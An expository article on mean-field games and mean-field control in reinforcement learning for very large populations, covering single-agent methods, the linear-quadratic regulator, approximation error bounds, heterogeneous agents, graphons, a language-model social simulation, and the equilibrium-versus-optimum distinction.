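# Mean-field games and mean-field control for reinforcement learning in very large populations with distributed information

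## The problem of learning among very many agents

Mean-field games and mean-field control are mathematical models of decision-making in very large populations, such as the drivers on a road network or the devices on an electricity grid. Both replace the individuals with a single statistical distribution that describes the whole population. A mean-field game describes how the population behaves when every member looks after its own interest, while mean-field control is used to find how the members should behave to do well on average. Both models now matter to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, because methods that work well for one learner become unusable when thousands learn at once.

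### One agent

The standard model of a single learner is the Markov decision process. At each time step the agent is in a state x, picks an action u, incurs a cost c(x, u) and moves to a new state x′ with probability P(x′ | x, u). "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action. Much of the literature uses rewards to maximise instead of costs to minimise, which is the same problem with the sign changed.

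A policy π is a rule for acting: π(u | x) is the probability that the agent takes action u when it is in state x. The value function of a policy gives the total cost to expect from a starting state x if the agent follows that policy from then on:

V(x) = E[ c(x₀, u₀) + γ c(x₁, u₁) + γ² c(x₂, u₂) + … | x₀ = x ]

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later costs count for less and keeps the sum finite. An optimal policy minimizes V(x) at every state x. Anyone who knows P and c can compute such a policy by working through the states repeatedly, a technique that goes back to Richard Bellman. Reinforcement learning is for an agent that does not know P and c and sees only the states and costs it encounters.

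Q-learning handles this case by keeping a table. The entry Q(x, u) estimates the cost of taking action u in state x and acting optimally afterwards. After every step the agent corrects one entry:

Q(x, u) ← (1 − α) Q(x, u) + α [ c(x, u) + γ min over u′ of Q(x′, u′) ]

Each update moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards the cost just incurred plus the lowest estimate for any action in the next state. Once the table is accurate, the agent picks the action with the lowest entry. In *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, Carmona and Laurière (2026) state that the table converges to the true values under the usual conditions that step sizes shrink over time and the agent explores enough. They add that performance deteriorates quickly as the number of states or actions grows, because the table needs an entry for every state-action pair.

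Policy gradient methods do without the table. The policy has adjustable parameters θ, for example the weights of a neural network, and J(θ) is the expected total cost of using it. The learner repeatedly takes a small step downhill, of size η:

θ ← θ − η ∇J(θ)

A learner that does not know P cannot calculate the gradient ∇J(θ) and has to estimate it from trial runs. REINFORCE, a classic estimator, weights each action by the cost that followed and makes actions followed by high costs less likely. Another approach changes the parameters slightly at random many times and uses the resulting costs to infer which direction reduces the cost.

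### The linear-quadratic regulator

For a policy built from a neural network it is hard to prove that these downhill steps end at the best policy. Theorists therefore often start from a problem simple enough to solve exactly, the linear-quadratic regulator. Its state and action are vectors of numbers, and the state evolves as

x′ = Ax + Bu + w

where A and B are fixed matrices and w is random noise with mean zero. The cost of a step is xᵀQx + uᵀRu, with Q and R matrices that set how heavily to penalise a state far from zero and a large action. The aim is to minimise the average cost per step over a long run. Under standard conditions the best policy is linear, u = −Kx, so the search for a policy reduces to a search for one matrix K, the gain.

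Putting the policy into the dynamics gives x′ = (A − BK)x + w. If every eigenvalue of A − BK has absolute value below 1, disturbances die away. If some eigenvalue lies outside that range, the state grows without limit and the cost is infinite. The stabilising set is the set of gains for which the system does not blow up:

{ K : ρ(A − BK) < 1 }

Here ρ is the spectral radius, the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue.

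One example, with one-dimensional state and action, is x′ = 1.2x + u + w, with noise of variance 1 and Q = R = 1. Without control, the state grows by a fifth at every step. With u = −Kx the multiplier becomes 1.2 − K, so the system is stable when 0.2 < K < 2.2. The average cost is then (1 + K²) / (1 − (1.2 − K)²). Its minimum is about 1.95, at K ≈ 0.79. The cost rises to about 11 at K = 0.25 and about 52 at K = 0.21, and it goes to infinity as K approaches 0.2.

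Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards a Theoretical Foundation of Policy Optimization for Learning Control Policies* that this steep rise in cost acts as a barrier. A learner that starts inside the stabilising set and takes small enough descent steps never leaves it, because leaving would require the cost to increase. The learner does need a stabilising gain to start from.

In one dimension the set of stabilising gains is an interval, but in general it is not convex, so the midpoint between two stabilising gains can fail to stabilise the system. For a two-dimensional example, let A be zero and B the identity matrix, so that x′ = −Kx + w. A gain with a 4 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere stabilises the system, since it removes any disturbance within two steps. A gain with its only 4 in the bottom left corner does the same. Their average has a 2 in both corners and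 doubles the size of a disturbance at every step. The set is connected, however, as Hu and colleagues note, so a learner that moves in small steps is not cut off from the best gain.

Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, proved that gradient descent reaches the best gain from any stabilising start, even when the learner must estimate the gradient from simulated runs. Gradient descent can get stuck at a poor solution on non-convex problems like this one, but a property called gradient dominance prevents that here. Their proof concerns a single controller that observes the whole state.

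### Many agents

When N agents share one environment, each chooses an action, and the next state and every agent's cost depend on all the actions together. If each agent has k possible actions, there are k^N joint actions. With 2 actions and 100 agents, there are 2^100, or about 1.27 × 10^30. A computer trying a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all in a single state. If each agent also has its own state with m possible values, there are m^N joint states, and a joint Q-table needs an entry for every pair of joint state and joint action. Neural networks can compress the table, but as Carmona and Laurière observe, the agents may still need a lot of data to explore joint actions and learn to coordinate.

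The linear-quadratic model avoids the exponential growth. For 100 agents whose states and actions are single numbers, the joint gain is a 100 by 100 matrix, and its 10,000 entries are manageable. But every agent still needs to know the current state of all 99 others before it can act, unless most of those entries are zero.

If each agent runs Q-learning or policy gradient by itself and treats the others as part of its environment, that environment is non-stationary, because the other agents' policies change as they learn. Suppose that 100 commuters choose between two equally good roads every morning, and that the delay on a road grows with the number of cars. On Monday 80 of them take the northern road and conclude that the southern one is faster. On Tuesday most of those 80 switch, so the southern road is now the slower one. The convergence guarantee for Q-learning does not cover this case,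 because it assumes a fixed transition kernel P.

It also matters what the agents want. In the cooperative case they share one objective, for instance the average of their costs, and there is a best joint policy to look for. In the non-cooperative case each agent minimises its own cost Jᵢ, which depends on its own policy πᵢ and on the policies π₋ᵢ of all the others. "Best" then has no single meaning, and the usual substitute is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by deviating alone:

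Jᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Jᵢ(π′, π₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every alternative policy π′

*Learning in Mean Field Games* (Laurière, Perrin and colleagues, 2024) also uses the ε-Nash equilibrium, a looser version of the Nash equilibrium in which no agent can improve its result by more than ε. It is important for large populations, where an exact equilibrium is often unattainable and a small ε is good enough.

An equilibrium need not exist if every agent must commit to a definite action, but it does exist under mild conditions if agents may randomise. Cardaliaguet (2021), in *A short course on Mean field games*, proves this for games in which everyone moves once, and also proves that a symmetric game has an equilibrium in which all players use the same randomised strategy. In the commuter example, the drivers are in such an equilibrium if each tosses a fair coin every morning to choose a road. A driver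 who expects the other 99 to do this faces the same expected traffic on both roads and has no reason to do anything else. With a common strategy, there is only one policy to find instead of N, and mean-field theory exploits this.

Even when a Nash equilibrium exists, finding it is intractable in general, according to *A Survey on Large-Population Systems and Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cui, Tahir et al., 2022). The cooperative problem is NEXP-complete when each agent sees only part of the system, so it provably has no polynomial-time algorithm, and the complexity is already high with two agents. These are worst-case results for problems without special structure, which is why research on large populations looks for structure to exploit.

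### Training and execution

Some of the difficulty depends on what information is available during training and during execution. Training is centralised when one learner collects the states, actions and costs of all agents, and decentralised when each agent learns only from its own experience. Execution is centralised when one controller observes the whole system and chooses every agent's action, and decentralised when each agent chooses its own action from what it can observe.

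If training and execution are both centralised, the population becomes a single Markov decision process with k^N joint actions, for N agents with k actions each. If both are decentralised, each agent learns independently. This takes little computation and scales to any number of agents, but each agent's environment is non-stationary because the others are also learning. A common compromise is centralised training with decentralised execution. Developers train the agents in a simulator where everything is visible, then deploy each one with a policy that needs only local observations.

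Cui and colleagues describe several methods of this kind. MADDPG trains each policy with a critic, a network that estimates costs or rewards from the actions of all agents, and discards the critic after training. QMIX combines separate values for each agent into a joint value function, so that an agent that improves its own value also improves the joint one. Its published tests went up to 8 agents. A critic that takes in every agent's actions still grows with the population, so the compromise deals with non-stationarity better than with scale. Parameter sharing, in which all agents use and train one common policy, handles large populations more easily. It did very well on cooperative benchmarks, but as of 2022 the common benchmarks had at most about 10 agents, and there were few convergence guarantees.

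Mean-field reinforcement learning usually keeps centralised training and decentralised execution, and also assumes that the agents are symmetric. In the cooperative setting of Carmona and Laurière, a central unit learns one policy for the whole population, and each agent then draws its own actions from that policy.

### Where the mean-field idea came from

The mean-field idea comes from statistical physics and is older than reinforcement learning. A physicist who studies a gas cannot follow the forces between every pair of particles. If the particles are alike and each has a negligible effect, the physicist can instead follow one typical particle as it responds to the average influence of all the others, the "mean field". The same simplification reduces the number of joint actions to consider. If 100 agents each choose between two actions, and only the number choosing the first matters, there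 are 101 cases instead of 2^100.

Economists developed a similar idea separately. In 1964 Robert Aumann analysed markets with a continuum of traders, in which no single trader affects the outcome. David Schmeidler and later Andreu Mas-Colell defined non-cooperative equilibria for games with a continuum of players. Most of this work was static, with each player moving once, although Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Rosenthal published a dynamic version in 1988.

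The modern theory appeared twice in the mid-2000s. The French mathematicians Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions introduced the name in a series of papers that includes *Jeux à champ moyen. I* (2006), where they cite Aumann's markets. In a longer survey, *Mean field games* (2007), they explain that they chose the term by analogy with statistical mechanics, and that they have in mind a very large number of rational players with limited information about the game. Lions later put the connection more strongly in his lectures. According to the summary in the Collège de France's *medium field games*, classical mean-field physics is the special case in which the players have no choice.

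Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines worked independently as control engineers, motivated by problems such as power control in wireless networks. In *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games* (2006), they argue that ordinary Nash strategies are impractical because each agent would need full information about the states and parameters of all the others. In their alternative, each agent responds optimally to a guess at the behaviour of the population as a whole, and the guess is right if the combined responses reproduce it. They had first worked this out for agents with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, where explicit calculation is possible.

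Both groups assumed a known model, and for years most numerical work did the same, solving differential equations for the population and for a typical agent. These solvers are reliable in low dimensions but generally fail in high ones. Laurière and colleagues give this as the reason for using reinforcement learning, which needs only a simulator and can handle complicated environments, while the mean-field approximation deals with the large number of agents. The approximation introduces an error, which under suitable conditions shrinks as the population grows.

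## Replacing the agents with a distribution over states and types

The mean-field approximation takes two steps. The first replaces the list of all the agents' states with the share of agents in each state, which loses nothing if the agents are interchangeable. The second treats those shares as if the population were infinite, which introduces the error.

### From a list of agents to a distribution

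Carmona and Laurière use a computer network as a running example. Each computer is either defended or undefended, and either infected or susceptible, which makes four possible states. A network of 100 computers therefore has 4^100 possible configurations, or about 1.6 × 10^60. If the computers are all alike, however, a computer's risk depends on its own state and on how many computers are in each state, not on which ones. For 100 computers, there are only 176,851 possible sets of counts.

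Arabneydi and Mahajan (2016), in *Linear Quadratic Mean Field Teams*, give an exact definition of the property behind this saving, which is exchangeability. Write x, u and w for the lists of all the agents' states, actions and random disturbances, f for the function that produces the next list of states, and c for the cost of a step. Let σ be the operation of swapping agents i and j in a list. The two agents are exchangeable if their states, actions and disturbances have the same dimensions and

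f(σx, σu, σw) = σ f(x, u, w)

c(σx, σu) = c(x, u)

The first equation means that swapping the agents before a step has the same effect as swapping them afterwards. The second means that the swap leaves the cost unchanged. When every pair of agents passes this test, the other agents affect any one of them only through the empirical distribution, which is the share of agents in each state:

μᴺ(x) = (number of agents in state x) / N

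If the actions of the others matter as well, the distribution has to cover pairs of a state and an action.

In linear-quadratic models even the distribution is more than an agent needs, and its average will do. Take agents whose states are single numbers, and leave actions and noise aside. Because the agents are exchangeable, the next state of each one must weight its own state by some number a and the state of every other agent by the same number b:

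xᵢ′ = a xᵢ + b × (sum of the other agents' states) = (a − b) xᵢ + bN x̄

Here x̄ is the average over all N agents. Arabneydi and Mahajan prove the same result for vector states and actions with quadratic costs. The result is exact for any number of agents, even two.

The second step also requires the model to keep the same form as N grows. For instance, the delay on a road must depend on the share of drivers who use it, not on their number. Each agent must have only a small influence on the others, typically of order 1/N, which Carmona and Laurière call weak coupling.

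### What happens as the population grows

Suppose that each of N drivers independently takes the northern road with probability 0.3. The share of drivers on that road then has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7 / N). For 100 drivers, the standard deviation is about 0.046, so the road typically carries 30 cars, give or take 4 or 5. For 10,000 drivers, it is about 0.0046, or 3,000 cars give or take 46. Having 100 times as many drivers reduces the standard deviation of the share by a factor of 10, and in an infinite population the share would be exactly 0.3.

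The calculation assumes that the drivers choose independently. That may be true on the first morning, but by the second they have all reacted to the same traffic, so their choices are correlated. In a large population this correlation is weak, because the traffic they reacted to was nearly deterministic, and reacting to a constant does not create correlation. Mathematicians call this result propagation of chaos. "Chaos" is an old term from statistical physics for independence between particles. It propagates in the sense that if the agents start out independent, any small group of them stays nearly independent at every later step, and the dependence shrinks as N grows.

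Carmona and Laurière give a version for discrete time. They run the N-agent system and the infinite-population system with the same policy and the same random draws. As N grows, at any fixed time step, each agent's state converges to the state it would have in the infinite population, and the empirical distribution converges to the limiting one. The main condition is that an agent's next state depends continuously on the distribution. If the cost per step is also continuous and bounded, the population's average cost converges as well.

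The limiting distribution follows its own evolution equation. If all agents use the policy π, the share of agents in state y at the next step is

μ′(y) = Σ over x of μ(x) Σ over u of π(u | x) P(y | x, u, μ)

The equation multiplies the share of agents in each state x by the probability that an agent there moves to y, then sums over x. Because P may depend on μ, the equation is generally nonlinear.

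Suppose, for example, that an infected computer recovers with probability 0.2 each day, and that a susceptible one catches the infection with probability 0.5m, where m is the infected share. The equation becomes m′ = 0.8m + 0.5m(1 − m). An infected share of 10% grows to 12.5% after one day and 15.5% after two, and eventually settles at 60%. In a real network of 100 computers with 10 infected, the number infected a day later is 12.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.4. In a network of 10,000 with 1,000 infected, the average is 1,250 and the standard deviation is 24.

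An infinite population also simplifies each agent's decision. One agent among N contributes 1/N to the distribution, which goes to zero as N grows. *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* (2026) therefore keeps the path of the distribution fixed when a single agent changes its policy. This representative agent faces an ordinary single-agent control problem, with rewards and transition probabilities that vary over time in a known way. The remaining difficulty is that the agents' common policy must produce this same path.

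Simulation also takes less computation. According to Carmona and Laurière, each step takes on the order of N² operations if every pairwise interaction is computed, but only on the order of N if agents interact through a few averages.

### How large the error is

Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, calculate the error for games that last H steps. Their measure is exploitability, the most that one player could gain by deviating while the others keep to the common policy. Suppose that π* is an exact equilibrium for the infinite population, so that its exploitability there is zero. If all N players of the real game use π*, its exploitability is at most of order

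H² (1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) / √N

The number L measures how sensitive the population is to its own distribution. If two populations use the same policy and their distributions differ by δ, one step later they differ by at most Lδ. The theorem assumes the following:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and the reward for a step lies between 0 and 1.
- All players face the same rules, and the others affect a player only through the distribution over states.
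- The players' starting states are independent draws from one distribution, and there is no common noise later on.
- Rewards and transition probabilities are Lipschitz in the distribution, which means that when the distribution changes by δ, they change by at most a constant times δ.

The proof tracks the difference between the real and predicted distributions. Each step adds sampling noise of order 1/√N and multiplies the existing difference by up to L. Because rewards are Lipschitz, the effect on payoffs is limited. Yardim and colleagues apply this argument once to a player who follows π* and once to a player who deviates, and the two errors together bound what a player can gain by deviating.

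The bound depends heavily on L. The sum in the formula never exceeds 2 when L = 0.5, and it equals H when L = 1. With L = 2 and 20 steps, the sum is about a million, and bringing the bound back to its value for L = 0.5 would take about 275 billion times as many players.

For stationary games, which have no last step and use a discount factor γ, the bound is of order 1 / ((1 − γ)³ √N) if L is at most 1. At γ = 0.99, the factor 1 / (1 − γ)³ is one million.

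The rate is the same for cooperative populations. Carmona and Laurière cite a theorem for finite sets of states and actions without common noise, in which a policy's expected discounted value with N agents differs from its mean-field value by order 1/√N. For continuous states, the whole distribution can converge much more slowly than a single average, and its rate usually depends on the dimension. Carmona and Delarue proved a bound of order N^(−1/(d+4)) in 2013 for continuous-time games with d-dimensional states, which Yardim and colleagues list among earlier results. In two dimensions, halving that bound takes 64 times as many agents, compared with 4 times as many for a 1/√N bound.

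In simulations, the error shrinks at the expected rate when the conditions hold. In one experiment in *Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning without Synchrony* (Shan Yang, 2026), agents choose one after another among five resources, each of which is worth less the more agents have chosen it. The distance between the predicted and actual distributions was 0.019 with 50 agents and 0.003 with 2,000. The population grew by a factor of 40, and the error fell by a factor of about 6.3, which is the square root of 40.

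### Where the approximation breaks down

Threshold effects violate the continuity assumption. Suppose a bridge closes whenever more than 30% of drivers use it, and each driver uses it with probability 0.3. The bridge never closes in the infinite population, where the share is exactly 30%, but it closes on nearly half of all days in a finite population, and adding drivers does not reduce this discrepancy.

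A steep slope can do as much harm as a jump if the game lasts long enough. Yardim and colleagues prove this with a game of six states and two actions that meets all the assumptions of their theorem. On average, half of the players start on the left and half on the right, and in each round of two steps every player moves to one side or the other. The probability of moving to the right is one half if exactly half of the players are there, but it rises steeply, reaching 1 when the right has a modest majority. In the infinite population the split stays even forever. With N players the initial split is off by order 1/√N, and the imbalance grows about fivefold each round. For 10,000 players a typical initial imbalance is half a percentage point, and everyone is on the same side after about three rounds. With a million players it takes about five rounds.

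The rewards in this game make the mean-field equilibrium a bad policy once the players have bunched together. Unless N is at least of order 2^H (about a billion for 30 steps), its exploitability is of order H, the worst possible order because the total reward over H steps is at most H. Yardim and colleagues note that a different, simpler policy has low exploitability per step over a long horizon, so the mean-field solution does badly even though the real game is not especially hard.

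Their lower bound for stationary games shows that exploitability can fall more slowly when players are more patient. If L may exceed 1, exploitability in some games falls no faster than N^(−log₂(1/γ)). With γ = 0.9 and a million players, this expression equals 0.12, compared with 0.001 for 1/√N. With γ = 0.99 it equals 0.82, so even a million players hardly reduce the error.

These are worst cases, designed to be unstable. The lower bound for finite games does not apply when the population affects rewards but not transitions, because L is then at most 1. Simple congestion models are often like this, because traffic makes a trip take longer but does not change where the road leads. For other models, it is sensible to simulate the population from two slightly different starting distributions and check whether the difference grows.

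Strong ties between particular agents are a separate problem. In a convoy, each truck has to react to the truck in front, and the average position of all trucks doesn't help it keep a safe distance. Carmona and Laurière recommend ordinary multi-agent methods when pairwise ties are strong, agents are few, or agents differ in ways that matter.

Common noise, meaning randomness that affects all agents together, does not average out. Suppose drivers take the northern road with probability 0.5 on rainy days and 0.1 on dry days, and it rains on half of all days. The average share of drivers on that road is still 0.3, but its standard deviation is 0.204 with 100 drivers and 0.200 with 10,000.

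The mean-field approach still works here if we condition on the weather. The drivers are then nearly independent, and the error around the conditional mean is again of order 1/√N. But the mean field stays random, and its evolution equation takes the common shock as an extra input. In Carmona and Laurière's computer network, the common shock is the intensity of attacks. A central planner that randomises its instructions also adds common noise, because every agent receives the same draw.

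Nobody can compute the path of the mean field in advance in a model with common noise, so a good policy generally has to respond to the mean field as it changes, and agents must observe or estimate it. Economic models often include common shocks, so *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts both the distribution and the common noise as part of the representative agent's environment.

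### Averaging actions instead of states

The term "mean-field reinforcement learning" often refers to a different shortcut, which Yaodong Yang and colleagues introduced in 2018. They keep a Q-function for each agent j but replace the actions of all the others with an average:

Q(s, uⱼ, u₋ⱼ) ≈ Q(s, uⱼ, ūⱼ)

Here s is the state of the whole system and ūⱼ is the mean action of agent j's neighbours. If agents choose between two roads, ūⱼ is the share of neighbours who take the northern one. The approximation removes the exponential number of joint actions, but it does not shrink s, which, as Shan Yang points out, still contains what every agent observes.

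The mean field is the distribution of agents over states, and the mean action summarizes what they are doing at one moment. When all agents follow the same policy, the mean field determines the expected share taking each action, but the distribution generally can't be recovered from the mean action.

Shan Yang's main objection, published in February 2026, is that the mean action is undefined when some agents are idle. For example, a taxi carrying a passenger is not choosing where to look for the next one, so it has no action to include in the average. Yang argues that using each idle agent's most recent action instead introduces a bias that does not shrink as N grows. It also undermines the convergence guarantees, which require agents to respond to the current policy's actions.

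The distribution over states does not have this problem, since an idle agent is still in some state. If a share b of the agents acts at each step and the rest move according to a passive rule P₀, the evolution equation becomes

μ′(y) = Σ over x of μ(x) [ b Σ over u of π(u | x, μ) P(y | x, u, μ) + (1 − b) P₀(y | x, μ) ]

Yang proves that the exploitability of the resulting equilibrium is at most C/√N, where C does not depend on how many agents act at once. The proof assumes Lipschitz conditions, that crowding lowers the value of a state, and that deviations in the distribution shrink from one step to the next. The last assumption can hold for some values of b and fail for others, so the guarantee does not cover every schedule in every system.

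With 100 agents in the five-resource game, Yang's learned policy earned between 1.109 and 1.158 per agent, whether the agents chose one at a time, all at once or in batches. A rule that picks the best resource at the moment earned 1.107 when agents chose one at a time, but only 0.5 when they all chose at once, because it sent everyone to the same resource. Yang did not test a mean-action method with outdated actions, so the case against using one has no experimental support here.

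### Agents of different types

Agents in real populations are rarely identical. *Natural Actor-Critic Converges Globally for Hierarchical Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives the examples of strategy games with different kinds of units and road networks with different kinds of junctions. The usual remedy is to sort the agents into K types, so that agents of the same type are exchangeable, and to keep one distribution for each type. Formally, the type can be a part of the state that never changes.

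Adding types makes the approximation worse, because each distribution now describes fewer agents. Mondal, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *On the Approximation of Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, calculate by how much in cooperative problems. They assume that rewards and transitions are Lipschitz, that rewards are bounded, and that the effect of the population does not change with its size. If there are Nₖ agents of type k and N in total, the error is proportional to one of two expressions:

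- (1/N) Σ √Nₖ, if each type influences the agents in proportion to its share of the population
- Σ 1/√Nₖ, if the distribution within each type matters separately, however small the type is

In both cases the factor of proportionality grows with the square roots of the numbers of states and actions. For 10,000 agents in equally large types, the two expressions have these values:

| Number of types | Agents per type | Influence in proportion to share | Each type matters separately |
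|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 2,500 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 25 | 400 | 0.05 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.10 | 10 |

Rare types matter only in the second case. If a city has 9,991 cars and 9 ambulances, the first expression is still about 0.01. But if everybody's outcome depends on the share of ambulances that are busy, the second expression applies, and it is about 0.34 because an infinite population is a poor approximation of nine vehicles. The number of samples needed by the learning algorithm of Mondal and colleagues grows with the inverse cube of the error, so halving the error takes eight times as many samples.

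Linear-quadratic models avoid the approximation error. Arabneydi and Mahajan call a system partially exchangeable if its agents fall into types of this sort. Their example is a company that controls a city's air conditioners and groups them by size and design. One average per type then describes exactly how the agents affect each other, for any number of agents. If every agent observes its own state and all K averages, the optimal policy is linear and can be found by solving K + 1 Riccati equations, the standard matrix equations for optimal gains. One equation per type gives the gains for an agent's deviation from its type's average, and the last gives the gains for the averages together. The size of the equations does not depend on the number of agents.

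Luo and colleagues use the same split for learning when the model is unknown. Their algorithm treats the types and the averages as separate subsystems, and the amount of computation it needs does not depend on the number of agents either.

In a game, agents of different types may also have different reward functions. *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games* (2025) gives each population its own policy and distribution, and measures each population's exploitability separately. At an equilibrium, every population's exploitability must be zero.

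### Dominant agents and networks

Types do not help with an agent that is powerful on its own, such as the operator of an electricity grid, because its influence does not shrink like 1/N and a distribution cannot represent it. A major-minor model keeps this major player as an individual and replaces only the many minor players with a mean field. Randomness in the major player's behaviour acts much like common noise because it affects all the minor players at once. *Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mean Field Games* (Cui, 2024) develops such models for both games and cooperative control, and Arabneydi and Mahajan extend their own linear-quadratic results to major-minor models.

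On a network, every agent may be influenced by a different set of others. If the network is dense, meaning that the typical agent interacts with a fixed fraction of the population, a graphon can describe it. A graphon is a symmetric function W(a, b) with values between 0 and 1, where a and b are positions between 0 and 1. Each agent has a position, and W gives the strength of the tie between the agents at any two positions. Agent i then responds to a distribution of its own, in which each other agent j counts in proportion to W(aᵢ, aⱼ):

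gᵢ(x) = (sum of W(aᵢ, aⱼ) over the other agents j in state x) / (sum of W(aᵢ, aⱼ) over all other agents j)

A constant W gives the ordinary mean field. If W is constant on blocks, the positions fall into groups that work like types. For road traffic, *Graphon Mean-Field Subsampling for Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Anand, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) suggests W(a, b) = exp(−β|a − b|), so that nearby vehicles matter most.

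Anand and colleagues cite earlier work that puts the error of the graphon approximation at order 1/√N, the same as for identical agents. But each agent now has to compute its own weighted distribution from the whole population at every step. They instead let each agent observe only κ others, sampled at random with probabilities proportional to W. The learned policy falls short of the optimum by order 1/√κ, up to logarithmic factors. In their simulated warehouse, the robots' average return rose steadily with κ.

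The amount of data needed grows like κ, the number of sampled neighbours, raised to the power of the number of states times the number of actions. This is far slower than exponential growth in N, but it can still be prohibitive. With five states and three actions, the exponent is 15, so sampling ten neighbours gives a figure of order 10^15.

Many real networks are sparse. In a social network, for example, people do not gain more friends just because another million members join. As the population grows, the fraction of it that each person is linked to shrinks to zero, so the limiting graphon is zero everywhere. Averaging over a few neighbours also leaves more randomness. If an agent has four neighbours and each independently takes the northern road with probability 0.3, the share who take it has a standard deviation of 0.23, however large the network is.

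When every agent has only a few neighbours, its policy can instead depend only on the agents close to it in the network. This works if influence fades with distance, but Anand and colleagues note that it becomes intractable as neighbourhoods grow. For networks of intermediate density, *Learning Mean Field Games on Sparse Graphs* (Fabian, Cui and Koeppl, 2024) replaces graphons with graphexes, which can also describe the limits of sparse networks. *Learning Mean Field Control on Sparse Graphs* (2025) studies the cooperative version.

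### A population of language models

*MF-LLM* (Mi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies the mean-field idea to a population of language-model agents. It simulates how users of the Chinese social network Weibo react to an event such as a rumour. Having every simulated user read every other user's comments would soon take too much computation, so a short text summary of the reaction so far takes the place of the mean field. One language model rewrites this summary after each batch of comments, and a second writes the next comments based on the summary and each user's profile.

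Mi and colleagues tested the system on about 4,500 real events. Another language model classified the real and simulated comments by features such as sentiment and stance, and the researchers measured the difference between the two sets of distributions using Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence was 47% lower than for simulations without a mean field, in which each agent received its profile and the topic, sometimes with a few recent or popular comments. The approach worked across seven subject areas and with four underlying models. Removing the summary or the special training method made the results up to 118% worse.

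The 1/√N theorems do not cover this system. A written summary can leave out something that affects the next comment, whereas an exact distribution over states leaves out nothing that matters when agents are exchangeable. All the agents read the same summary, so a mistake in it acts as common noise, and adding more agents would not average it out. Mi and colleagues trained the agents to imitate real users, so the simulation predicts what a crowd will do rather than computing an equilibrium or a best common policy.

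## Equilibrium or social optimum, the two mean-field problems

Replacing a population with its distribution leaves open what counts as a solution. A mean-field game and a mean-field control problem can have the same dynamics and cost functions, and differ only in whether the mean field changes when the policy does.

### Both problems in one notation

Angiuli, Fouque and Laurière (2021), in *Unified Reinforcement Q-Learning for Mean Field Game and Control Problems*, write the two problems with a single cost function. Suppose that one agent follows the policy π while the distribution of the population follows a given path μ = (μ₀, μ₁, μ₂, …). The agent's expected discounted cost is

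J(π; μ) = E[ c(x₀, u₀, μ₀) + γ c(x₁, u₁, μ₁) + γ² c(x₂, u₂, μ₂) + … ]

An agent starts in a state drawn from μ₀, chooses its actions using π, and moves to a next state drawn from P(· | xₜ, uₜ, μₜ). We write μ^π for the population distribution's path when every agent uses π.

A solution of the mean-field game is a policy π̂ and a path μ̂ that meet two conditions:

- Best response: J(π̂; μ̂) ≤ J(π; μ̂) for every policy π
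- Consistency: μ̂ = μ^π̂

The first condition holds the path fixed because one agent cannot move it, and the second requires the common policy to reproduce that path. The exploitability of a policy π is J(π; μ^π) minus the minimum of J(π′; μ^π) over all π′.

A policy π* solves the mean-field control problem if it minimises J(π; μ^π). The path μ^π changes with π, as if all agents switched policies together. Since this minimisation includes the equilibrium policy, an equilibrium cannot have a lower average cost than the optimum.

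All solutions of the control problem have the same cost because it is a minimisation, whereas the game is a fixed-point problem whose equilibria can differ in cost. Suppose that people choose between two messaging apps, and that using an app costs 1 plus the share of people on the other one. Everyone using the same app is an equilibrium, at a cost of 1 per person. An even split is also an equilibrium, because both apps then cost 1.5, even though it has the highest average cost of any split.

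Solutions of both problems generally depend on time, even if the rules never change, because the distribution keeps moving. Many learning algorithms aim at a simpler stationary version, in which individuals still move between states but the distribution has settled, so a single distribution replaces the path. Angiuli and colleagues also consider a newcomer who joins a settled population from some other starting distribution. They prove that this version has the same solutions as the stationary one if every admissible policy lets agents get from any state to any other and does not lock them into a fixed cycle.

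### Two roads

A simple example that goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou shows the gap between equilibrium and optimum. A large population of drivers chooses between a ring road, where the travel time is always 1, and a shortcut, where the travel time equals the share m of drivers who use it. Each driver chooses once, so there are no states to track.

Whenever m is below 1, the shortcut is faster than the ring road, so drivers on the ring road gain by switching. The only equilibrium is therefore m = 1, where everyone takes the shortcut and has a travel time of 1, the same as on the ring road.

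A planner would minimise the average cost instead:

C(m) = (1 − m) × 1 + m × m = 1 − m + m²

The derivative, 2m − 1, is zero at m = 1/2, where the average cost is 3/4. Half of the drivers have a cost of 1 and the other half have a cost of 1/2. Drivers can reach this split with a common policy if each tosses a fair coin.

No driver has a higher cost at the optimum than at the equilibrium, but the optimum is not stable. A driver who tosses the coin has an average cost of 3/4, while one who always takes the shortcut has a cost of 1/2, so the exploitability of the optimal policy is 1/4. *From Nash Equilibrium to Social Optimum and vice versa* (Carmona, Dayanıklı and colleagues, 2023) calls this gain the price of instability. It also studies populations in which some agents defect while the rest keep to the planner's policy. If 10% of the drivers defect here, the shortcut carries 55% of the traffic.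 Defectors then have a cost of 0.55, and loyal drivers have an average cost of 0.775. The average over the whole population rises only from 0.75 to 0.7525, so a few defectors do little harm overall, but drivers have little incentive to stay loyal.

With a toll of 1/2 on the shortcut, drivers compare m + 1/2 with 1, and traffic settles at m = 1/2. Each driver's total cost, including the toll, is still 1, but the toll raises revenue of 1/4 per driver. If the operator refunds this equally to all drivers, whichever road they took, each driver's net cost falls to 3/4.

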